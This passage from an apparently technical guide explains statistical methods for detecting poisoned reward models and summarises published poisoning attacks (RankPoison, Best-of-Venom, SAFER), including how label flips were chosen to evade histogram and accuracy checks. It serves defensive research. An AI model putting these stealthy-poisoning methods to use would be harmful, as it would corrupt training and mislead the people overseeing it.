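If poison affects a fraction ε of the responses, it can't move the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above ε. At any cutoff, only the affected responses can change sides. Let H(x) be the share of affected responses that would score at or below x without the poison, and G(x) the share that do so with it. All other responses keep their scores, so

F_poisoned(x) − F_clean(x) = ε · (G(x) − H(x))

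Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1 and the left side can't exceed ε. This bound holds when the scores are on a fixed scale and aren't centred, since centring would also change the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. The bound doesn't include ordinary variation between models.

In the illustrative case, the poison raises 200 of 20,000 responses by 2 standard deviations. Suppose that clean scores are normal and that the target responses would otherwise have scored like the rest. The gap between the cumulative distributions is widest at x = 1, halfway between the old and new averages of the target responses:

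D = 0.01 × (Φ(1) − Φ(−1)) ≈ 0.007

The usual 5% critical value for two samples of 20,000 is 1.36 × √(2/20,000), or about 0.0136. The poison's effect is about half of that. A stronger poison wouldn't be much easier to detect, because a shift of any size on 1% of responses can't contribute more than 0.01. With a shift of 2 standard deviations, the effect would reach the critical value only if the poison affected about 2% of the responses or the checker scored about 79,000 of them.

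The table gives the expected values of several statistics. Values in the middle column are on the clean model's scale, which the checker can approximate by using ordinary responses as an anchor. Values in the last column are calculated after the checker standardises the poisoned scores over the whole set.

| Statistic | Clean | Poisoned, clean scale | Poisoned, standardised over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
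| Average | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.09 | 3.46 | 3.37 |
| Responses above 3.09 | 20 | 47 | 39 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

The average moves by 0.02 standard deviations, but the expected number of responses above the old 99.9th percentile rises from 20 to about 47. About 28 of the 47 are target responses, although such responses make up only 1% of the set. Standardising over the whole set hides part of the rise, because the poison slightly increases the average and spread used in the calculation.

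Clean models often have different tails, so a raised tail count can't establish poisoning. A count of 47 would be very unlikely by chance if both models' scores were exactly normal. But by a standard approximation, a clean candidate with skewness about 0.3 higher than the reference model's would have just as many extra responses above the cutoff, and the two Skywork releases differed in skewness by 0.8. A raised count is still a good reason to read the responses in the tail, but comparing the two models' scores for each response, which the next section covers, is much more informative.

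A tiny change in the distribution can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the starting policy writes target content in 1% of its responses to a prompt, and the poison raises the scores of those responses by 2 standard deviations. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, equals one standard deviation of the scores, the odds of target content under the best policy are e², or about 7.4, times the starting odds, and the share of responses with target content rises to about 7%. With β at half a standard deviation, the share rises to about 36%.

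### Testing scores that come from the same text

The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes two independent samples, but here both models score the same responses. A good response tends to score high with both, so the two distributions resemble each other more than those of independent samples would. With a correlation of 0.875, as in the illustrative case, the critical value is about 0.008 by a rough calculation, instead of 0.0136. The standard test would therefore miss some real differences. Even with the lower value, the poison's contribution of 0.007 would usually be too small to detect.

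A paired permutation test takes the shared text into account. It asks how large the distance would typically be if it made no difference which model produced which score:

1. Calculate the distance between the two models' standardised scores.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' scores for all responses to that prompt.
3. Standardise both lists again and recalculate the distance.
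4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, starting from the original scores each time.
5. Count how often the recalculated distance is at least as large as the original one.

If that happens b times in B repetitions, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). Swapping whole prompts keeps the responses to each prompt together. The same procedure works for the Wasserstein distance, the skewness or the tail count, even when some scores are tied.

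A small p-value still doesn't mean the candidate is poisoned, because with 20,000 responses the test may well detect harmless differences between two clean models, such as those caused by different random seeds. The checker should also calculate the distance between each pair of reference models. If those distances are around 0.03, a distance of 0.03 between the candidate and a reference model is unremarkable, whatever its p-value.

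### A poisoned policy whose answers scored higher

An early poisoning experiment shows why a shift towards better scores shouldn't be reassuring. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a policy write longer answers, which cost more when a service charges by the token. Their attack, RankPoison, only swapped preference labels. They used the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs, and built both the reward model and the policy from LLaMA-7B.

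The attack first selected pairs whose chosen response was shorter than the rejected one. From these, it kept pairs with a small margin under a clean reward model, up to a quarter of the training set. It then swapped the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length, which made up 5% of the training set.

The second step made the attack harder to notice. Swapping a pair changes its loss under the clean model by its margin m, since −log σ(−m) is larger than −log σ(m) by m. A swapped pair with a small margin therefore conflicts little with what a clean model would learn, and it is also unlikely to stand out in a histogram of margins.

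The experiment compared RankPoison with a clean baseline and with swapping a random 5% of pairs whose chosen response was shorter:

| Measure | Clean | Random swaps | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs on which the reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety pairs | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Policy's average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
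| Policy's harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Average score of the policy's answers under the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |

The policy poisoned with RankPoison wrote a longer answer than the clean policy for 73.1% of prompts. In a histogram of scores from the clean reward model, its scores were shifted slightly upwards, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The change in the average is small and has no error range, so it could be chance. But a separate moderation model also judged a larger share of the poisoned policy's answers harmful. Someone who looked only at the histogram could have concluded that the poisoned policy was slightly better.

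The direction of the shift depended on which pairs the attacker chose. Without the filter for small margins, the average score fell to 2.10, harmful answers rose to 16.7%, and answers grew to 116 tokens. An attacker can therefore avoid a visible drop by accepting a weaker effect.

These histograms show a clean model's scores for the finished policy's answers, so nobody could have drawn them before reinforcement learning. They don't show how the poisoned reward model's own scores were distributed. The experiment shows only that a favourable shift in scores doesn't prove safety.

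The first row of the table is more useful for checking a reward model, because the checker can calculate it before training the policy. The share of pairs on which the longer response scored higher rose by almost 9 points, while safety accuracy fell by only 1. But the checker will find this only if they think to look at length. When Wang and colleagues made the effect depend on whether a question began with "How", the share rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on those questions and by less than 1 point on the others, so a figure for all questions combined would have understated the effect.

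Removing suspicious training pairs didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and retrained. The policy still wrote longer answers than the clean policy for 65.3% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12.0%.

### What the advice to monitor scores rests on

The survey of reward models for reasoning recommends tracking score distributions both during reinforcement learning and after deployment. It also recommends watching rejection rates and disagreement between verifiers.

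The advice is sensible, but the survey cites no experiment that tests it and gives no statistic or threshold for deciding when a distribution has changed too much. It discusses reward hacking and responses that drift away from the reward model's training data, but doesn't mention poisoning in this context. Tracking one reward model's scores over time is also a different task from comparing two reward models on fixed text. During reinforcement learning, scores should rise even with a clean reward model, because the policy is trained to increase them.

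## Finding narrow content that scores too high

A histogram doesn't record which response received which score. If poisoning raises a mediocre response's score from −0.5 to 1.5 because the response praises a company, it only moves from one crowded part of the histogram to another. The change is much easier to see in the response's score difference, which is the candidate's standardised score minus the reference model's. That difference is about 2 here, while score differences between two clean models in the illustrative case have a standard deviation of 0.5.

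### Why score differences are more sensitive

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes whatever the two models agree on, such as how clear or accurate a response is. If two clean models' standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, their score differences have this standard deviation:

√(2(1 − ρ))

In the illustrative case, a poison effect of 2 is two standard deviations of the scores but four standard deviations of the differences. The advantage of using differences disappears when the correlation falls to 0.5, and below that the differences are noisier than the scores.

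Even unrelated public models may agree closely enough for the subtraction to help. Christian and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score more than 7,000 Wikipedia topics as answers to the question of which "thing, person, or concept" is the greatest ever. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55. If scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.76, and the differences between two models' standardized scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Agreement may differ for full-length responses, so the checker should measure it on the scored set.

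The table shows what a cutoff of 2 would catch in the illustrative case, where the poison raises the scores of 200 of the 20,000 responses by 2 standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the difference between clean models | Target responses above the cutoff | Other responses above the cutoff | Target content as a share of flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |
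| 0.7 | 100 | About 40 | About 70% |
| 1.0 | 100 | About 450 | About 18% |

The cutoff always flags half of the target responses because their differences centre on 2. By comparison, the upper tail of the candidate's histogram contained only about 28 target responses, mixed with about 19 others. Even in the worst row of the table, target content makes up 18% of the flagged responses, compared with 1% of the scored set.

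A weaker poison is harder to catch this way. If it raised the scores of target responses by 1 instead of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between clean models, the cutoff of 2 would catch only about 5 of the 200. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 would catch about 32 but also flag about 27 other responses.

### Running the check

1. Calculate the score difference for every response. Do this once with the standardised scores and again after centring them within each prompt.
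2. Rank the responses by score difference, flag those beyond a cutoff, and read both ends of the list.
3. Group the flagged responses by topic, using a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning).
4. Test which words, names, lengths and sources are more common among the flagged responses than in the whole scored set.
5. Write down each suspected pattern as a specific claim and test it on fresh responses.

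Centring removes prompt constants, but it also shrinks the poison's effect from 2 to 1.5 in the illustrative case. If ordinary variation is independent from one response to the next, its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.43, so the effect drops from 4 standard deviations to about 3.5. If half of the variance between clean models comes from prompt constants, centring raises the effect to about 4.9 standard deviations. The checker won't know which case applies, so it's worth ranking both with and without centring.

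The bottom of the list matters because an attacker may want to lower the scores of something, such as a competitor's product. Whoever reads either end of the list should also read some unflagged responses, mixed in without labels, because people can find a pattern in almost any list.

### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff based on the average and standard deviation works poorly when there are many outliers, because the outliers inflate both figures. A rule based on medians is more robust. Let d be the score difference for a response. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median:

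MAD = median of |d − median(d)|

robust score = (d − median(d)) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A common choice is to flag robust scores above 3.5 or below −3.5. In the illustrative case, the upper limit is a score difference of about 1.75, and about 138 of the 200 target responses and about 5 others exceed it.

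The advantage of the MAD is greater when target content is more common. Suppose target content makes up 10% of the scored set and the checker has standardised the scores using only ordinary responses. The poison then raises the standard deviation of the differences from 0.5 to 0.78. A cutoff 3.5 standard deviations above the average would catch only about 3% of the target responses. The same rule with the median and MAD would catch about 44%.

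Both rules assume that ordinary differences are roughly normal, but real differences may have heavier tails. If they followed a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, about 35 ordinary responses, instead of fewer than one, would exceed the cutoff of 2 in the illustrative case. A checker with two reference models can estimate the number of false alarms by applying the same rule to the difference between their scores.

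### Testing which content stands out

Clustering works best when the flagged responses share a subject, but promoted content can appear in responses on any subject. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes a poisoned answer about avoiding wrinkles that ends by praising Coca Cola for preventing thirst. Another answer tells a long story about bed bugs and mentions the drink only in its last sentence. An embedding of the whole response would probably place the first near skincare and the second near pest control. The checker can find what they have in common by embedding each sentence separately and counting words and names.

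Each count needs a comparison with chance. Suppose that K of the N responses in the scored set contain a certain name, and that k of the n flagged responses contain it. If flagging had nothing to do with the name, about nK/N of the flagged responses should contain it. The probability of finding k or more by chance is

P = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k to the smaller of K and n

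Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the bottom row of the earlier table, 550 responses are flagged, and 5.5 of them would be expected to contain target content by chance. About 100 do, which is too many to plausibly be due to chance.

A name alone gives a weaker signal than a name combined with a tone. Suppose 600 responses name the company but only 200 of them praise it. About 16.5 of the 600 would be flagged by chance, and the expected number is about 109. That is 6.6 times as many, well below the factor of 18 for praise alone. Labelling each mention as positive, negative or neutral therefore makes the test more sensitive.

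The checker can also compare the average score difference of a slice with that of the other responses. This needs no cutoff and can reveal effects too weak to produce outliers. If poison raised the scores of the 200 target responses by only 0.2, almost none would pass the cutoff of 2, but their average would be more than five standard errors above zero. However, the checker has to define the slice first, and clean models can also differ on a slice. A later section explains how to judge such differences and correct for testing many slices.

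Length needs a separate test because an attack like RankPoison can make a reward model favour longer responses. A flagged group may also share a style rather than a subject. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also discovered biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answer order. If the flagged responses are mostly flattering or overconfident, the candidate may just be more prone to a common fault than the reference model is.

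### Confirming a pattern on fresh responses

The top of a ranked list always contains some responses that are there by luck, so the checker can't use the same responses to both find a pattern and confirm it. A good confirmation uses pairs of new responses that are as similar as possible except for the suspected content. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure the effect of an attribute this way:

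effect = average of [score with the attribute − score without it]

They ask a language model to make the smallest edit that adds or removes the attribute. They repeat the final tests with rewriting models from three companies to avoid mistaking one model's writing habits for the attribute.

The checker should compare the effect in the candidate with the effect in the reference model. In the illustrative case, the candidate's effect would be about 2 larger. Each pair includes the ordinary variation of two responses, so the comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.7 per pair, and 50 pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.1. *Alignment Tampering* used the same kind of paired responses to test for a preference for a single keyword. A confirmed difference doesn't prove that someone caused it deliberately.

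### What Best-of-Venom found

Best-of-Venom provides the clearest evidence that poison can have a large effect on narrow content. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (about 44,000 preference pairs) and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP, about 349,000 pairs based on Reddit votes). On each dataset, they ran one attack to promote positive statements and another to promote negative statements about each of six entities: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. This made 24 attacks in total. The poisoned pairs made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP.

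Google's PaLM 2 produced the target responses by lightly rewriting the originally preferred ones to mention the entity with the chosen sentiment. The table shows how often the 3B reward models preferred a target response to its original, along with the models' clean accuracy.

| Measure | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
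| Preference for target responses, positive sentiment | 30.5% | 95.2% | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Preference for target responses, negative sentiment | 13.9% | 80.4% | 67.4% | 88.5% |
| Preference for target responses, average | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

Clean accuracy did not reveal the attack, even though the preference for target responses rose by 66 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 25 points on SHP. With about half as many poisoned pairs, the average preference fell only to 86.2% on HH-RLHF and 78.7% on SHP.

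As a rough comparison with the illustrative case, the poison shifted the margins between target responses and originals by about 1.9 standard deviations on HH-RLHF and 0.9 on SHP, assuming the margins are normally distributed with the same spread in clean and poisoned models. Margins between near-copies probably vary less than scores over a whole scored set, so the shift may be smaller when measured in standard deviations of those scores, as in the illustrative case. The assumed effect of 2 may therefore be optimistic, especially for SHP.

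The SHP results also show why the checker needs a reference model. The clean SHP model preferred target responses 64.7% of the time. A checker who saw only this figure might suspect poisoning, even though the model was not trained on the poisoned pairs. The model may have favoured PaLM 2's writing over that of Reddit users. Length explains little of the preference, because always picking the longer response would select the target one only 56.8% of the time. No fixed threshold would suit both datasets, because 65% on HH-RLHF would have been almost three times the clean rate.

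On HH-RLHF, however, length is a confounder. The original answers were short, so adding a mention of the entity usually made them longer. Always picking the longer response would select the target response 76.8% of the time. An over-representation test on such data might flag both long responses and the entity's name.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also replaced each entity with a similar one, for example Coca Cola with Pepsi and Shell with BP. The poisoned models' average preference fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP, so the models were responding partly to the name itself. The drop varied greatly between attacks. In the HH-RLHF attack that promoted positive statements about refugees, the preference fell only from 95.4% to 91.4% when the text said "migrants" instead. In the attack against Antifa, it fell from 82.8% to 37.2%.

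A checker who compares praise for Tesla with praise for Ford could miss much of the effect, because the poison may have raised both. It is better to compare each version with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and then compare the candidate's result with the reference model's. The checker should also include hostile mentions, because in a simpler version of the attack on HH-RLHF, the reward models scored a mention with the opposite sentiment higher than the original response more than 99% of the time.

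### From the reward model to the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained policies against the poisoned reward models with best-of-N training, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring one. They ran three rounds and counted an attack as successful if target content became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of responses at the end. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. With positive sentiment on HH-RLHF, the policies produced target content for 3% to 14% of prompts at the start and more than 99% at the end, for every target entity.

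They report that, with one exception, attacks on the policy succeeded only when the reward model preferred target responses at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was the attack promoting negative statements about Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, which reached 71.4%, but the policy still produced target content for 11.2% of prompts after three rounds. The other three attacks below 82.8% failed.

Three of the 20 attacks that reached the 82.8% level still failed, all on SHP. In one of these, the reward model preferred positive statements about Coca Cola 94.0% of the time, yet the policy made them for only 6.1% of prompts. A checker shouldn't use 82.8% as a pass mark, because it comes from 24 attacks with one kind of policy and one training method. Those attacks also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, so the policies had already learned to produce some target content.

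Baumgärtner and colleagues chose the entity and sentiment and built their test pairs to match. A checker wouldn't know the entity or the sentiment. The results show that the signal is large on the right content, but they don't show that a checker would find it.

Sampling responses from the policy can help with this, because the policy has to write some target content for the reward model to reinforce it. If an attack is about to succeed, the samples should contain examples of that content. Among the 18 successful attacks, the lowest starting rate of target content was 0.8%, again for negative statements about Coca Cola on HH-RLHF. At that rate, 5,000 samples would contain about 40 examples, which score differences could reveal without anyone guessing the entity. This is an inference from the published rates, and an attack with a trigger could still avoid detection.

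### Attacks on a single outcome

The target may be much narrower than a company or a political group. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who can't write new responses but can flip some preference labels to promote or demote a chosen outcome. The paper tests these attacks on simulated robot control, Atari games, recommendations and safety training for a 7B language model.

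In the language model experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels made the attack succeed nearly 100% of the time. Many of the other experiments needed between 1% and 10% of the data for similar success. Wu and colleagues also tried defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. These didn't work consistently, and the language model attack remained almost fully effective against them.

A scored set will rarely contain the exact outcome that the attacker chose to promote or demote. If the poison also changes the scores of similar responses, a checker could still find a small cluster of unusual scores around the target. How far the effect spreads is uncertain, because the attack can succeed without changing the scores of similar responses.

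### Scanning a reward model's vocabulary

A checker can find some outliers without choosing topics in advance by scoring every possible short answer to a question. Christian and colleagues did this in 2025 with their "greatest thing" test, which scored about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They call the highest-scoring answers optimal tokens and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal tokens.

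The scan found outliers that few people would have listed in advance. One Gemma-based model ranked "sonder", a word invented in 2012, above "hope" and "joy". A Llama-based model by the same developer gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. When the models ranked Wikipedia topics instead, one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

None of these results is evidence of poisoning, but a checker who scanned only one of those models might well suspect that someone had poisoned it to promote sportswear. The checker should run the same scan on the reference model and rank the answers by the difference between the two models' scores. Using two models with the same base helps this comparison. In an analysis that Christian and colleagues cite in their 2026 study, the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how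 differently two models ranked tokens.

Asking opposite questions is also useful. Most answers that scored well as the "best thing ever" scored poorly as the "worst thing ever", but a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends". A name that an attacker had promoted on every topic might also score well on both.

A scan of single tokens misses most names that span several tokens, such as Planned Parenthood. The 2025 study also used an optimisation method to search for longer high-scoring answers, but this needs access to the weights, and many of the results were ungrammatical. A checker with only scoring access can take the simpler approach of scoring a long public list of names, such as Wikipedia article titles.

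One experiment in the 2026 study tested whether a comparison of vocabularies could recover a planted preference. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma language model to favour ten words associated with authority. They then tried several ways of ranking the words by how much the new model differed from the original. The most sensitive was this one, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to a word:

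½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The logarithms alone gave high rankings to junk that neither model would write. Weighting them by the average probability removed most of it. The experiment used language models, so it doesn't show how well a scan would work on reward models. A checker can still apply this idea by prioritizing outliers that the policy is likely to write.

### Letting a language model propose the patterns

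For full-length responses, a language model can propose the patterns. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, a language model is given several responses to the same prompt with their scores, and it suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention that the aim is to find faults, since it might then repeat biases described in its training data. The method merges similar suggestions, measures their effects with edited pairs, and generates variations on the most promising ones. Finally, it tests the remaining attributes on held-out prompts.

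Wang and colleagues applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2, using 20 prompt topics. After filtering and a manual check, 17 candidate biases remained. For 10 of these, both required effects were statistically significant on unseen test data: the reward model favoured the attribute, and a separate language model judge disliked it. The method also found that the reward model often favoured responses with three spaces between words. In a follow-up to another finding, adding invented details about fictitious events raised the score by 2.5 points on average.

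A checker looking for poisoning should replace the judge with a reference model. The judge might not flag a polite sentence praising a company, and the method would then discard the sentence, however high the candidate scored it. Comparing the candidate's score with a reference model's would show whether it was unusually high.

The reward model Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The checker should therefore rank score differences within each prompt topic as well as over the whole scored set.

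Other recent methods also work without a fixed list of suspected attributes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for the score gaps in 50 response pairs and keeps the ones that pass a test with edited responses. It found six possible biases in a Mistral-based reward model, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide the search for responses that it scores wrongly.

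These methods look for general faults, and a random sample can easily miss narrow poison. If target content makes up 1% of responses, 50 random pairs (100 responses) contain one example on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Giving the language model the responses with the largest score differences should work much better, because half or more of them could contain target content. But the model can still only propose patterns that appear in the responses it is given. For example, Wang and colleagues traced the triple-spacing discovery to a single sampled response that happened to contain a typo.

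## Comparing accuracy category by category

An attack that degrades the reward model across a whole category, for example by making it prefer harmful answers to refusals, may leave no name or phrase that stands out in a ranked list. The clearest sign may be a drop in accuracy in that category while accuracy in the others holds steady. Measuring accuracy requires reliable labels for which response is better, so these checks usually start with public benchmarks.

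### What the categories measure

The best-known benchmark, RewardBench, comes from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has four main categories:

| Category | Pairs | Why the chosen response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | It usually comes from a much stronger model or has a much higher rating |
| Chat hard | 456 | It follows the instruction, while the rejected response often looks good but answers a slightly different one |
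| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Its maths is right or its code has no bug |

A fifth part pools test sets from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues give it half the weight of the others, partly because it is noisy. They note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some of these older sets to between 60% and 70%.

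*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 cases in six subsets. In five of them, each case has one correct response and three rejected ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%.

| Subset | Cases | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot false statements |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Pick the right answer |
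| Safety | 450 | Prefer an appropriate refusal |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the response that answers the actual question |
| Ties | 102 | Score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the correct ones |

The benchmark is more sensitive to small faults because each prompt has three rejected responses. If a reward model ranks the correct response above each rejected one 95% of the time, and these results are independent, it gets about 86% of prompts right. At 93%, it gets about 80% right, so a 2-point drop in pairwise accuracy becomes a drop of more than 5 points on the benchmark. The effect will usually be smaller in practice because real results for the same prompt are not independent.

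The ties subset could be adapted to look for promotion attacks. A typical question asks for a colour of the rainbow, and part of the subset's score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A checker could write similar questions about likely targets, such as "Name a car manufacturer". A reward model poisoned to promote Tesla might score "Tesla" far above "Ford", even though both answers are correct.

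RewardBench is now mainly of historical use for ranking reward models, because the best ones score close to its maximum. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a 70B reward model that scored 95.1 on RewardBench but only 70.9 on RM-Bench and 70.5 on RMB. *RewardBench 2* reports scores about 20 points lower than on the original. More recent work, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives category results for both versions and also includes RM-Bench.

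A checker can still use the old benchmark, since looking for poisoning is different from ranking good models. High clean accuracy leaves plenty of room for accuracy to drop and reduces sampling error. But easy pairs tend to have large margins, which a weak poison may not reverse, so it makes sense to run both versions.

### How an average can hide a fall

*RewardBench 2* calculates its overall score as an unweighted average of the six subset scores. A 12-point fall in the safety score lowers that average by only 2 points, and gains in other subsets can offset the drop completely.

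Yue and colleagues report an example that involves no poisoning. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, judge cases from five of the six subsets, with and without grading criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for each question. The criteria hardly changed the average accuracy, which went from 57.04% to 57.01%. But safety accuracy fell from 69.6% to 53.4%, while accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The average gave these two subsets equal weight, although precise instruction following had only 60 prompts and safety had 350.

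A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category may also predict the quality of the finished policy better than its average accuracy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to label training data for copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the copies with direct preference optimisation and collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting policies and three untrained baselines. Accuracy predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.80, when the researchers summarised each reward model by its lower category scores instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Nine reward models are too few to establish this pattern, but the result is another reason to examine each category separately.

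A lower average score alone may not matter much. In reinforcement learning experiments for *RewardBench 2*, nine reward models with overall scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies whose average results differed by little more than 1 point. All nine had a starting model and training prompts that suited the policy. A large drop in one category is therefore more worrying than a small drop in all of them.

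### An attack that lowered safety but not chat

In *SAFER*, first released in 2025, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the clearest published case of poisoning that this check would reveal. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The clean 3B model scored 94.86% on RewardBench's safety category and 89.11% on chat. They then flipped the labels of 0.5% to 5% of the pairs (about 510 to 5,100) and trained new models.

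They compared three ways of choosing the pairs. The first was random, and the second, called reward-based, used the margins from a clean reward model. The third was their own method, SAFER, which used a clean reward model's internal activations to find pairs that strongly taught the model to prefer safe responses. Each cell in the table gives safety accuracy first and chat accuracy second, in percent.

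| Model and selection | Clean | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 2.5% flipped | 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, random | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.7 / 90.2 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.9 / 89.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 |
| 3B, reward-based | 94.9 / 89.1 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 54.5 |
| 3B, SAFER | 94.9 / 89.1 | 86.9 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 |
| 1B, random | 92.3 / 89.4 | 93.2 / 91.9 | 91.9 / 89.9 | 92.0 / 88.3 | 92.8 / 84.1 |
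| 1B, reward-based | 92.3 / 89.4 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.5 |
| 1B, SAFER | 92.3 / 89.4 | 83.1 / 89.1 | 79.7 / 89.1 | 78.1 / 87.7 | 71.8 / 91.3 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels, chosen with SAFER's selection method, lowered the 3B model's safety accuracy by 8 points, or 59 of the 740 pairs. Chat accuracy was slightly higher than in the clean model. Flipping 5% lowered safety accuracy by almost 20 points and still didn't lower chat accuracy, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the problem.

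Reward-based selection lowered accuracy in both categories. At 5%, the 3B model was barely better than chance on chat, so a developer would probably reject it as a bad reward model without suspecting an attack. Random flips had almost no effect on safety accuracy but lowered chat accuracy by about 5 points at the highest rate, for both model sizes. Careless labelling of these datasets is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in safety accuracy when chat accuracy stays steady.

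However, the category where accuracy falls doesn't always show what the attacker wanted. In another test on the 1B model, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rank the pairs by safety. Flipping 5% of the labels based on that ranking left safety accuracy at 91.9% but lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%.

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, but a separate experiment gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. Shi and colleagues randomly removed 2% to 10% of the training pairs, without flipping any, and retrained. The 3B models' safety accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%, while their chat accuracy ranged from 89.1% to 92.7%. The 8-point drop in safety accuracy is well outside this variation, but the small gains in chat accuracy could be part of it.

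They also tried eleven other settings of their method on the 1B model. With 5% of labels flipped, safety accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 80.1%, and chat accuracy from 86.3% to 92.2%. The size of the effect depended heavily on the settings, but the pattern was always the same.

Cleaning the data can also create an accuracy gap. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that their method ranked as least helpful for safety, the 3B model's safety accuracy rose to 96.5%. A reference model trained on data cleaned this way would beat an unpoisoned candidate trained on the full set by 1.6 points.

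These results come from small reward models trained only on safety data. In a larger mixed dataset, 510 flipped pairs would be a smaller share of the data and might do less damage. The experiments also didn't train a policy with the reward models, so they don't show how much of the damage would pass to one.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

A benchmark contains only a sample of the pairs that it could have contained, so every accuracy figure has some sampling error. For accuracy p on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

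1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the clean 3B model, this gives errors of ±1.6 points on safety and ±3.2 points on chat. Some subsets of the newer benchmark have much larger errors. An 8B reward model trained for *RewardBench 2* scored 44.4% (±7.7 points) on precise instruction following and 61.7% (±7.0 points) on math.

These errors are larger than they need to be for comparing two models, because both models judge the same pairs. If a pair is difficult or has a wrong label, both will often get it wrong, and that doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the pairs on which exactly one model is right matter:

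- b is the number of pairs that only the reference model gets right.
- c is the number of pairs that only the candidate gets right.

The candidate's accuracy is lower by (b − c)/n. McNemar's test compares b with c. If both models are equally accurate on this kind of pair, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

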